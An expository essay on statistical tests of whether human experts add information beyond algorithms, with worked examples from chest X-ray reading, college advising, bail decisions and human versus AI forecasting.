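If the expert's judgement has no covariance with the outcome, the regression gives it a weight of zero and predicts the set's average outcome. The method can also handle richer input, such as a physician's written notes, if a more flexible model replaces the regression.

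The main theorem guarantees a gain over every model in the class. Outcomes and judgements lie between 0 and 1, and the errors are mean squared errors within set k. For any f in F,

error of the regression + 4·Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α

The proof starts by predicting the average outcome for every case in the set, which gives a mean squared error of Var(Y). Expanding the square shows that any model f has an error of at least Var(Y) − 2·Cov(f(X), Y). This covariance is at most α for models in the class, so none of them can reduce the error by more than 2α. Regressing Y on the expert's judgement Ŷ reduces the error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ). Because Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so this reduction is at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

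The covariance also provides a test. Suppose that the models give yes-or-no answers and that one of them accounts for everything the expert contributes within a set, so that judgement and outcome are independent given that model's answer. Any covariance between judgement and outcome must then come through the model's answer, which itself hardly covaries with the outcome. Alur and colleagues prove that in this case

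|Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)| ≤ √(α/2)

A covariance above this limit shows that no model in the class fully explains what the expert knows. The test is demanding because the limit involves a square root, which keeps it high even when α is small. A covariance of 0.05 counts as evidence only if α is below 0.005, so the models must be almost useless for prediction within the set. Both results describe whole populations, so an analyst with a few hundred cases must also allow for chance.

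### Eight algorithms and three radiologists

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays. They took eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition, where entrants had trained their algorithms on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists had also read the 500 images. The majority vote of five radiologists was treated as the correct answer, and the other three were the experts being tested. The main task was to detect atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference.

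Grouping the images by the algorithms' yes-or-no answers produced two sets. One consisted of 148 images that all eight algorithms had classified as positive. Since a constant answer has no covariance with anything, α is exactly zero there. Radiologist 1 had a true positive rate of 84.0 per cent and a true negative rate of 42.9 per cent on these images. Together with the other two radiologists' rates, these figures imply that 106 of the images were positive and 42 were negative. Radiologist 1's covariance with the truth is then

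(106/148) × (42/148) × (0.840 − 0.571) ≈ 0.055

and the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.055², or about 0.012. The table gives the same calculation for all three.

| Reader | Positives found (of 106) | Negatives found (of 42) | Correct (of 148) | Covariance | Guaranteed gain | Positive despite a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 59% |
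| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 47% |
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0 | none | no "no" answers |

Radiologist 1 was right about 72.3 per cent of the images and the algorithms about 71.6 per cent. The difference is one image, because the radiologist avoided 18 false alarms but missed 17 collapsed lungs. The radiologist's answers were still clearly informative. An image in this set has a 72 per cent chance of being positive, which rises to 79 per cent if radiologist 1 says "yes" and falls to 49 per cent if the answer is "no".

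A fall from 72 to 49 per cent is a large change in the prediction, but it barely crosses the point at which the decision would change. If a missed collapse is even slightly worse than a false alarm, the hospital should treat the image as positive whatever radiologist 1 says. The radiologist's "no" becomes useful if false alarms are worse. Radiologist 2's answers also carry information about the outcome, but they are even less useful for the decision. Radiologist 2 gave ten fewer correct answers than radiologist 1, and an image is still more likely than not to be positive after radiologist 2 says "no".

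In the theorem's comparison with the algorithms, about five-sixths of the improvement comes from correcting the algorithms' overconfidence. On these images they answer "positive" with no qualification and are wrong 28 per cent of the time, which gives a squared error of 0.284. Replacing that answer with a probability of 72 per cent lowers the error to 0.203 without any help from a radiologist. Adding radiologist 1's judgement lowers it further, to 0.187.

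Yes-or-no answers can also hide differences between images, because image classifiers normally calculate a score and then apply a cut-off. Two images that both count as positive may have had quite different scores, and those scores might have separated some of the 42 negative images from the rest. The result therefore shows that radiologist 1 added something to the eight algorithms' final answers, but not necessarily to their scores.

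A difference as large as radiologist 1's would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The evidence for the other two radiologists is much weaker, with p-values of roughly 0.03 and 0.05. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for fluid around the lungs and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For each condition, at least two radiologists beat the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. Results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs looked similar, but there were too few data to be confident.

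Models with similar training data and designs tend to make the same mistakes, so eight matching answers from algorithms can be much weaker evidence than eight independent opinions. Agreement among the algorithms may therefore not be enough reason to skip the human reader.

The same paper includes a study in which people did have extra information. Volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape room, a game in which teams solve puzzles to get out. They guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling. Alur and colleagues used boosting to build a predictor that no decision tree with up to five levels of questions could substantially improve. The predictor was right 72.2 per cent of the time, against 67.3 per cent for the best group of volunteers.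 Even so, the volunteers' guesses were related to the outcome in all three sets that the predictor produced.

These volunteers could see facial expressions and posture that the 33 features left out, so a better model of the same features might never replace them, though a model given the whole photograph might. The radiologists saw the same images as the algorithms, which makes their result more surprising and also easier for a better algorithm to overturn.

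### When other radiologists supply the truth

The "truth" in the X-ray study was a set of judgements about the same images, made by radiologists who share textbooks, training and habits with those being tested. Suppose that most radiologists read a certain faint shadow as a collapsed lung when the lung is healthy. The three radiologists under test would then agree with the five who voted, and the covariance would be positive, even though none of them had learned anything about the lung. An algorithm that correctly ignored the shadow would appear to have missed something.

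The vote can also hide expertise. If a radiologist correctly saw a collapse that the other five missed, the finding would count as a false positive. So the published rates measure how well each radiologist predicts colleagues' opinion, which is related to the presence of disease but not the same as it. The 2026 study of radiologists' decision value has the same weakness.

One way to deal with this is to use a more accurate test to establish the truth. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) studied 920 emergency patients in Türkiye who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan within four hours. A commercial system, hChestXR, and one emergency physician with ten years of experience each read the X-rays. The physician saw only the images, not the system's answers. Damar and Yaman judged both sets of readings against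 CT reports by radiologists who had not seen the system's output.

The published counts allow a full breakdown for atelectasis:

| System | Physician | Images | CT showed atelectasis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 49 | 47 | 96% |
| Positive | Negative | 69 | 42 | 61% |
| Negative | Positive | 105 | 38 | 36% |
| Negative | Negative | 697 | 26 | 4% |

Among images that the system classified as negative, atelectasis was about ten times as common when the physician reported it as when the physician did not. Shared habits of reading X-rays cannot easily explain this, because the diagnoses used as ground truth came from a different, more sensitive kind of scan. The physician was not a radiologist and was less accurate overall than the system (85.1 against 89.9 per cent).

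If misses and false alarms are equally bad, though, the physician's opinion should never change the decision, because whatever the physician says, atelectasis remains more likely than not when the system's answer is positive and less likely than not when it is negative. Calling an image positive whenever either the physician or the system does would find 38 more cases but add 67 false alarms, lowering accuracy to 86.7 per cent. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true for many conditions.

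The study tested only one physician and included only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan. Those doctors could see the system's output in routine practice, so it may have influenced who got a scan. Damar and Yaman had no access to the system's scores below its cut-off of 50. Scores just below the cut-off, such as 45, might have picked out many of the same images that the physician did. If so, the physician would add less information to the score than to the system's final answer.

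### Better models and results that expire

The eight algorithms in the 2024 study date from 2021 or earlier, and newer systems can do considerably more. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five models that write whole reports with radiologists' reports for 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists graded all the reports without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded unacceptable and clinically significant errors in 13.9 per cent of their gradings of the radiologists' reports, compared with 5.3 per cent for AIRead, a commercial model from a company where two of the researchers work. The other four models did worse than the radiologists, at 16.8 to 43.0 per cent.

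A doctors' strike had increased the radiologists' workload for part of that period, which may have hurt their performance. But AIRead's advantage was similar for reports by residents, who had read most of the X-rays before the strike. A more serious limitation is that the graders were again radiologists, though the researchers also checked individual findings against CT scans. In that check, none of the five models detected any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs).

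Other recent comparisons are mixed. A 2026 evidence review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, describes one study in which AI detected 99.1 per cent of abnormal chest X-rays and radiologists' reports identified 72.3 per cent. In another study, AI detected 98 per cent and radiologists 48 per cent, but the AI correctly cleared only 38 per cent of normal images, compared with 96 per cent for the radiologists. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested a model that looks for a bowel obstruction in children on abdominal X-rays. The model found 81.7 per cent of cases, and three radiologists found 49.7 per cent on average. Two of the three raised fewer false alarms than the model, though that difference could be due to chance.

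Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies published since 2019. AI alone sometimes did better than human readers and sometimes worse. Giving readers help from AI improved results more consistently, especially for less experienced readers. In one small study of fractures with CT as the reference, a radiologist was right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 76 per cent. In a large study of limb and pelvis X-rays, radiologists with AI were 97.6 per cent accurate, while two AI products alone were about 92 to 93 per cent accurate.

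Most of these figures cannot show whether radiologists add information to the newer models. AIRead's lower error rate is compatible with radiologists catching most of its errors or none of them. Finding out requires both the radiologists' and the model's results for each image, as in the Turkish study. There are reasons to expect either answer. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues describe a mammography study in which most of the images that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for the AI, which leaves less room for one to correct the other. They also describe a prostate-scan model that got worse on poor-quality images while the radiologists did not.

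Any result of this kind holds only for the class of models used in the test. Suppose someone adds a ninth algorithm that has learned to use the cue radiologist 1 relied on, and that gives a negative answer for the same 35 images. The set of 148 then splits into sets of 113 and 35. Radiologist 1 gives the same answer throughout each set, so the covariance falls to zero in both and the guaranteed gain disappears, even though the radiologist reads X-rays as well as before.

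The two-line proof shows that if a reader sees only what the model sees, the reader's contribution must shrink to zero as the class grows to include every function of the image. The same limit applies to a human rater who reads the same transcript as an AI monitor, but not to an emergency physician who also examines the patient. The proof doesn't show how soon a radiologist's contribution will reach zero, which is an empirical question. A result can also become outdated in the radiologist's favour, for example if a hospital changes its scanners and the model performs badly on the new images.

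Repeating the test for a new model takes little work because the radiologists do not have to read the images again. An analyst who has kept the images, the radiologists' readings and the outcomes can run the new model on the old images, form new sets and recalculate the covariances. The comparison is fair only if the developers did not train the new model on those images.

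## College advisers whose advice changes the outcome

The swap test assumes that an expert's judgement does not affect the outcome. This holds for radiologists, whose opinions cannot cause a lung to collapse. It was less secure for the emergency physicians, because a patient has to be in hospital to have an urgent procedure. It fails completely for college advisers, who warn students that they might fail a course in order to stop them from failing.

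*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University. The data come from a randomized trial of an advising programme that combined an algorithm that flagged at-risk students, regular reviews of degree plans and prompt advice. The trial put 520 students who entered in 2016 into the programme and gave 517 others standard advising. After four years, the programme had raised students' grade point average (GPA) by 0.16 points and their credits by 6. After six years, it had increased the graduation rate by 7 per cent.

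The programme therefore worked as a package. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the advisers' own judgement, partly because they also had lighter caseloads, about 150 students each compared with the university's usual 300. Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings, recording which of 20 types of advice they had given and often adding comments. But although the data came from a randomized trial, nobody randomized the advice itself, so the researchers had only observational data on whether the advisers gave the right advice to the right students.

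### Good advice that looks harmful

Suppose 200 students have identical administrative records, but half of them have some trouble that isn't in the record, such as a family emergency. Without advice, 20 per cent of the students in trouble would get high grades, and advice raises this to 40 per cent. Of the other students, 80 per cent would get high grades with or without advice. An adviser who talks to the students advises 90 of the 100 in trouble and 10 of the others.

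| | Students | High grades, in trouble | High grades, others | Share with high grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 100 | 36 | 8 | 44% |
| Not advised | 100 | 2 | 72 | 74% |

The advised students do much worse, although the advice harmed nobody and gave 18 students high grades they would otherwise have missed. Bad advice could produce the same totals. Suppose no student has any hidden trouble, and a second adviser picks 100 at random and gives them advice that cuts their chance of high grades from 74 to 44 per cent. Anyone who sees only the records, the advice and the grades cannot tell the two advisers apart.

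### A perfect warning that leaves no trace

Now suppose that 100 of the 200 students will fail without help, that the adviser warns exactly those 100, and that the help always works. All 200 students pass, so the warnings have no correlation with the outcome, and there are no informative pairs, since those require two students with different outcomes. The data would be the same if none of the students had been going to fail and the adviser had warned 100 of them at random.

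The correlation can also disappear when the help is imperfect. If 10 per cent of the unwarned students fail, and help reduces the warned students' risk of failing from 100 to 10 per cent, both groups fail at the same rate.

Hospitals have the same problem with predictive models. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When clinicians respond with fluids and steroids and the blood pressure holds, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore look the least accurate.

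Predictions can also make themselves come true. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital withholds an artificial lung from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. Some patients who might have lived die, and their deaths appear to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that such a model can harm patients even if it still does well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients once a hospital is using it. Researchers call predictions that affect what they predict "performative", a term that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses for both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

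### Expertly targeted action

Since a correlation could come from helpful advice, harmful advice or hidden differences between students, Schechtman and colleagues define expertise by cause and effect. Let A be 1 if the adviser takes a certain action and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 for a good outcome. X is the administrative record, and U is a piece of private information with two possible values. The notation do(A = 1) means that someone sets A to 1 whatever the adviser would have chosen. For a student with record x and private information u, an action is *expertly targeted* if it meets three conditions:

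1. **It is effective.** The action improves the student's chances: P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), x, u) > P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), x, u).
2. **It is targeted.** The private information makes the adviser more likely to act: P(A = 1 | do(U = u), x) > P(A = 1 | do(U = 1 − u), x).
3. **Its effect is heterogeneous.** The action improves the chances of a student with U = u by more than it would if U were 1 − u.

The adviser who helped the students in trouble meets all three. An adviser who recommends an excellent course to everyone fails the second, and one who uses private information to choose students for a course that helps everyone equally fails the third.

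No amount of data on X, A and Y can establish that all three conditions hold. The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data, only one of which involves expertise. The construction works for any probability p between 0 and 1, and eight typical students are enough to illustrate it when p = 1/2.

In the first situation, four of the eight students have a hidden need. The adviser gives advice to those four and to two of the others. Advice always works for students with the need and works half the time for the rest, and nobody does well without it. So five of the six advised students do well, and the two without advice do badly.

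In the second situation, there is no hidden need. The adviser has no private information and picks six of the eight students at random, and advice works for five students in six. Again, five advised students do well, while the sixth and the two without advice do badly.

Given enough students, the swap test would reject the null hypothesis in both situations, because advice and outcome are associated in both. When a judgement can change the outcome, even useful advice given to students chosen by coin flip would pass the test.

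Random assignment can distinguish these two situations. If the university chose at random whom to advise, 75 per cent of the advised students would do well in the first situation and 83 per cent in the second. When the adviser chooses, 83 per cent do well in both. The difference of 8 percentage points in the first situation comes from the adviser knowing whom to advise.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that a rejection by the test still implies that the action changes somebody's outcome, the adviser uses private information, or both. But the change could be for the worse, and the adviser could be using the information badly.

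They also prove that expertly targeted action produces a correlation unless effects cancel exactly. They consider exact cancellation rare, which is reasonable if the sizes of the effects are unrelated. But advisers and doctors try to bring people at high risk down to the same risk as everyone else, so successful help moves the effects towards cancelling. Even near cancellation would leave the test with little power.

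### Running the test on advice

The null hypothesis in the adapted test is A ⊥ Y | X. The researchers matched students on age, sex, school grades, entrance test scores, credits earned before college and expected family contribution to costs. They left out race because the university excludes it from its warning systems. Removing students with missing data left 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

They paired students within the same semester and randomly swapped the advice within pairs. They used 800 pairs to study whether students earned a GPA of at least 3.5 in the term they received the advice, and 700 to study whether students were still enrolled the next term. Because good advice can look harmful, they tested each intervention twice, once for an association with better outcomes and once for an association with worse ones.

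Twenty interventions and two directions make 40 tests for each outcome, enough for a couple to pass by luck. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Five interventions remained significant:

| Intervention | Outcome | Association | Informative pairs for and against | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
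| Develop degree plan | High GPA | Better | 70 to 41 | 0.040 |
| Schedule an appointment | High GPA | Worse | 76 to 45 | 0.040 |
| Correct schedule | High GPA | Worse | 55 to 32 | just under 0.050 |
| Progression issues | High GPA | Worse | 63 to 35 | just under 0.050 |
| Recommended schedule | Enrolled next term | Better | 24 to 8 | 0.040 |

These associations are much weaker than the 42 to 2 split for the emergency physicians. The enrolment result is especially fragile. Its reported p-value, 0.040, is the smallest that 1,000 artificial datasets allow (1/1,001) after the correction, which multiplies it by 40. The exact coin-toss calculation for a split of 24 to 8 gives about 0.0023, or 0.09 after the correction, so more artificial datasets would probably have moved the result above the significance threshold. The result also lost significance (p = 0.16) when the researchers excluded students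 of one adviser who had kept patchy logs, though it became stronger when they included students whose transfer status was unknown. Tests of whether first-year advice predicted outcomes after four years found nothing significant.

The choice of features is a more serious problem. The university had each student's grades from earlier terms, but the researchers matched students only on what it knew at enrolment, because the test is not designed for data that accumulate over time. Suppose an adviser looks up last term's poor grades and warns the student about falling behind, and the student does poorly again. The adviser will seem to have private information, though any algorithm could have used the same grades. This could largely explain the three negative associations. The researchers also had no record of the risk scores the advisers saw, so they could not test whether the advisers added anything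 to the algorithm actually in use.

Students' enrolment data never change, so the procedure will tend to pair the same two students term after term. If one of them keeps struggling and keeps getting warnings, the same difference can count several times, even though the test treats each term's pair as independent. No pairs matched exactly, which adds a further risk of false rejections.

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions may have been expertly targeted, because 5,615 of 8,385 belonged to the five significant types. The estimate counts every use of a type as potentially expert once the type as a whole passes the test. It also favours common types of advice, because they produce more informative pairs. The advisers referred students to disability services only twice, which produced no informative pairs, so the test could not have detected expertise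 there.

### What the advisers' notes added

The notes show that advisers learned things missing from the enrolment record. One student had a health condition and needed classes close together. Another was staying with friends and relatives because the family had no permanent home. A third felt unready for a mathematics course and wanted to take it in the summer. The adviser agreed after checking which summer courses the student had already taken.

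The notes also help explain why some advice went with poor grades. In 157 comments, advisers gave a reason for telling a student to schedule an appointment, and in 109 of them the reasons included low engagement, usually a missed appointment or a failure to book one. Students who miss appointments may simply tend to get lower grades, which is much more plausible than the advice lowering their grades. But a university could easily record missed appointments and give them to the algorithm, which would remove some of the advisers' advantage. The medical and family circumstances would be harder to record, because they vary so much and students may reveal them only to someone they trust.

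For the recommended schedule, the notes weaken the case for expertise. Whenever advisers gave a reason for discussing a schedule, they said the student had asked. Students who ask about next term's classes are probably planning to come back anyway. The researchers call this *nuisance confounding*, which means that something outside the record affects both the advice and the outcome without any skill on the adviser's part. There were also 81 comments in which advisers had tailored the schedule to the student, so the advice may have involved expertise that a yes-or-no record cannot capture.

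Only six of the 484 comments from meetings where advisers had worked on a degree plan gave a reason for it. So there is reasonable evidence that the advisers used private information, but much less evidence that using it improved outcomes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The university knew every student's grades, whatever the advice. In other settings, the decision determines whether the outcome is observed at all. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017, with bail as their main example. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the defendant is released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that a judge may set bail that the defendant cannot pay, so whether the outcome is observed can also depend on money.

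The swap test cannot work with such data, because an informative pair must include one released and one detained defendant, and the detained defendant's outcome is always missing.

Training a model on the released defendants does not solve the problem, because they are the ones the judge considered safe. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this works only if every kind of defendant has some real chance of release. If judges always detain a certain kind, the data include no released defendants of that kind to weight. Other methods estimate the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), they all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

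Rambachan (2022) proves in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that if the missing outcomes could take any value, any pattern of release decisions could be justified by some private information. Comparing judges with an algorithm, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York in 2018, therefore requires further assumptions. Rambachan interprets their comparison as assuming that all judges had the same private information and priorities.

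### Recovering the missing outcomes

New York assigns judges to defendants almost at random, so researchers can put limits on how many detained defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same record. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. If the other ten had been released too, between 18 and 28 of the 100 would have missed court. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. The two groups are alike apart from chance, so between 12 and 22 of the strict judge's 40 detained defendants would have missed court if released. That is 30 to 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of those the judge released. Because the records are identical, the strict judge must have known something that wasn't in them.

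Rambachan used such limits to look for judges' mistakes. If a judge releases a high-risk group but detains another whose risk is lower even under the worst assumption, private information cannot justify the choice. This argument assumes that certain characteristics, such as a defendant's history of missing court, matter to the judge only as signs of risk. Under that assumption, at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes, mainly about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases did at least as well as the judges, but letting it decide every case could do considerably worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates.

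Randomly giving some decision-makers AI assistance can also show whether it helps them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that such a trial can measure exactly how much the assistance changes the quality of decisions, provided that outcomes depend only on the decision and not on who or what made it. The trial can only put limits on how well the AI would do alone. If loan officers refuse an applicant whom the AI would accept, for example, nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

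Another remedy is for advisers to record each student's chance of failing without help before anyone acts on it. This would separate their prediction from their decision to intervene, but it would not show how the helped students would have done without help. The university would therefore also have to act on only a random subset of the warnings. In the example of the perfect warning, it could help 90 of the 100 warned students and withhold help from 10 chosen at random. All 10 would fail and all 100 unwarned students would pass, which would clearly show the adviser's skill.

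Ten students who could have passed would fail because the trial refused them help. Balcarcel and colleagues note that randomized trials of predictive models can be unethical, slow and expensive. A university could reduce the harm by delaying help instead of refusing it, or by randomizing only the cases where the adviser is unsure. Randomizing only those cases would leave the adviser's most confident warnings untested.

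People who review AI systems can prevent others from seeing whether their warnings were right in both of these ways. If a reviewer finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the predicted harm never occurs, and the warning looks like a false alarm. If the reviewer blocks the release, nobody sees what the system would have done, just as nobody sees whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Releasing a random subset of systems that reviewers consider dangerous would be indefensible if the possible harm were severe. A developer could instead keep the unfixed version and test it in isolation for the predicted failure, which would recover some of the missing outcomes, but only for failures that can occur in a test.

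## Professional forecasters and AI forecasters

Forecasting world events avoids most of the problems with testing advisers and judges. Someone who predicts whether the US central bank will cut interest rates has almost no influence on the decision, everyone learns the outcome, and people and AI systems can answer the same question on the same day. But the features include everything published by that day, and no two questions match on all of them. Analysts therefore hold the AI's forecast fixed instead and test whether the human forecast improves on it. As with any model score, an improvement could come from something other than private information.

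### Forecast encompassing

Economists have used a regression for this purpose since the 1980s, when Yock Chong and David Hendry proposed it for comparing models of the economy. One forecast *encompasses* another if the other adds nothing to it. Let p(AI) and p(human) be the probabilities that each gives to an event, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The regression is

Y − p(AI) = λ × (p(human) − p(AI)) + noise

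The left side is the AI's error, and the bracket is the gap between the two forecasts. If λ is zero, the gap has no linear relationship with the AI's errors, so the human forecast doesn't help correct them. Otherwise, the best combination is (1 − λ) × p(AI) + λ × p(human), where λ is the weight on the human forecast. Ray Fair and Robert Shiller used a version with a separate coefficient for each forecast, so the weights don't have to add up to 1.

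Suppose that two unrelated clues bear on each of 40 questions, and that the AI sees one clue and the human sees the other.

| AI's forecast | Human's forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 10 | 9 | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 10 | 1 | 30% |

Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. In this example, the AI and the human each score 0.21, but the average of their forecasts scores 0.19. When the AI's forecast is 70 per cent and the human's is 30, the gap is −0.4 and the AI's error averages −0.2. In the reverse case both signs flip. The other 20 questions have no gap and don't affect the regression, so λ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

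The average forecast is still too close to 50 per cent when the two forecasters agree. When both forecasts are 70 per cent, the event happens nine times in ten, because each forecast is based on a separate reason. Replacing the average forecasts with 90, 50 and 10 per cent would lower the score to 0.17.

Expanding the squares gives a general rule. If D is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts, then

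λ = 1/2 − (human's Brier score − AI's Brier score) / (2D)

The best combination improves on the AI's score by λ²D. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives this result for the case where the AI is the newcomer. Two forecasters who tie but sometimes disagree therefore get equal weights. A human who adds nothing to a well-calibrated AI scores worse than the AI by exactly D. A human who scores worse by less than D should still get some weight.

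However, a positive weight does not by itself show human insight, because a second run of the same AI model can also earn one. Two runs on the same question often give different answers but are equally accurate on average, so the formula gives the second run a weight of one half, although it has no information that the first lacked. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports such a gain for a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Averaging ten runs improved the score to 0.114, from 0.118 for a single run. To be worth consulting, a person should improve on the average of many runs.

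Poor calibration in the AI can also produce a positive weight on the human's forecasts. Suppose the AI forecasts 60 per cent for events that happen 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent for events that happen 20 per cent of the time. A person who sees only the AI's forecasts and changes them to 80 and 20 will get a weight of 1, but a line of code could make the same change. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts are biased towards 50 per cent, so an analyst should recalibrate the AI before running the regression. A weight of zero can also mislead if the human's forecasts improve accuracy on elections and reduce it equally on technology.

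### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI forecasting systems, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. In spring the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. A year before that, they led by a statistically significant 20 points over 93 questions.

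Individual professionals still do well. Four of them beat every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The near-tie between the teams does not show how often they disagree, or how much one could add to the other. In the spring results, the professionals scored better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The width of the interval implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a difference of 18 points means that one team gave that outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the other did.

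Under logarithmic scoring, an equal mixture of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the average of their scores. A rough calculation from the spring figures suggests that an equal mixture of the two teams' forecasts would score about 1 point higher than the bots and about the same as the professionals. The margin of error is nearly 2 points, so 99 questions are too few to show whether the professionals added anything. Metaculus could get a better answer by scoring the mixture directly over several seasons.

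The results of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, look better for AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters a bot. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, and that no AI had won before. But the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good, and contestants who want a prize may submit bolder forecasts than they believe. The result is good evidence that the best bots are now competitive with the best people, but it doesn't measure what either adds to the other's forecasts.

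ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions, has the same limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, who made their forecasts in a single round in July 2024. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered entirely different market questions. The regression uses the gap between the human and AI forecasts on the same question, so nobody can run it without shared questions.

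### Combining AI forecasts with markets and crowds

The best direct evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the traders' collective probability. Alur and colleagues regressed outcomes on the market price and the AIA Forecaster's probability, using non-negative weights that summed to 1. On their main dataset of 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, the market scored 0.111 and the AI scored 0.126, where lower is better. The combination scored 0.106. The AI's weight was 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 0.47.

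Adding the market's forecasts to the AI's cut the error by about 16 per cent, while adding the AI's forecasts to the market's cut it by about 4 per cent. Both contributed information, but replacing the market with the AI would have lost much more accuracy than ignoring the AI.

*ForecastGym* (2026) found no gain from adding AI forecasts to a market's. At the last point scored for each question, the average of four models scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176, where lower is better. An equal blend of the two scored 0.189, and a blend with a weight of only 0.2 on the models scored 0.179. These figures imply a mean squared gap of about 0.034 between the models' forecasts and the market's, so the best weight for the models would be slightly below zero. The models were much less accurate than the market, and their disagreements with it did not help correct its errors.

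Tiwari and colleagues, by contrast, improved existing forecasts by adding weak models. They used 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models had an error 25 per cent higher than the existing forecasts, but adding all four models to those forecasts still cut the error by 3.35 per cent (95 per cent interval 1.80 to 4.90). A later check on 1,173 separate questions found a gain of similar size, but it could have been due to chance.

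| Study and questions | AI alone | Existing forecast alone | Combined | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, 1,610 questions | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| AIA Forecaster, 76 questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| ForecastGym | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.2, set in advance |
| Tiwari and colleagues, 4,974 questions | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.073 | varies |

The models' weight varied with the number of participants. The models together got a weight of 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large market, the gain was close to zero. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that large crowds may already have most of the information the models could offer, though they did not vary crowd size experimentally.

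Their models were small by current standards and could not search for news, so some of the crowd's advantage probably came from having read the news. On 64 live markets, search improved the AIA Forecaster's score from 0.361 to 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market. A crowd that adds a lot of information to a model without search may therefore add little to a model with it.

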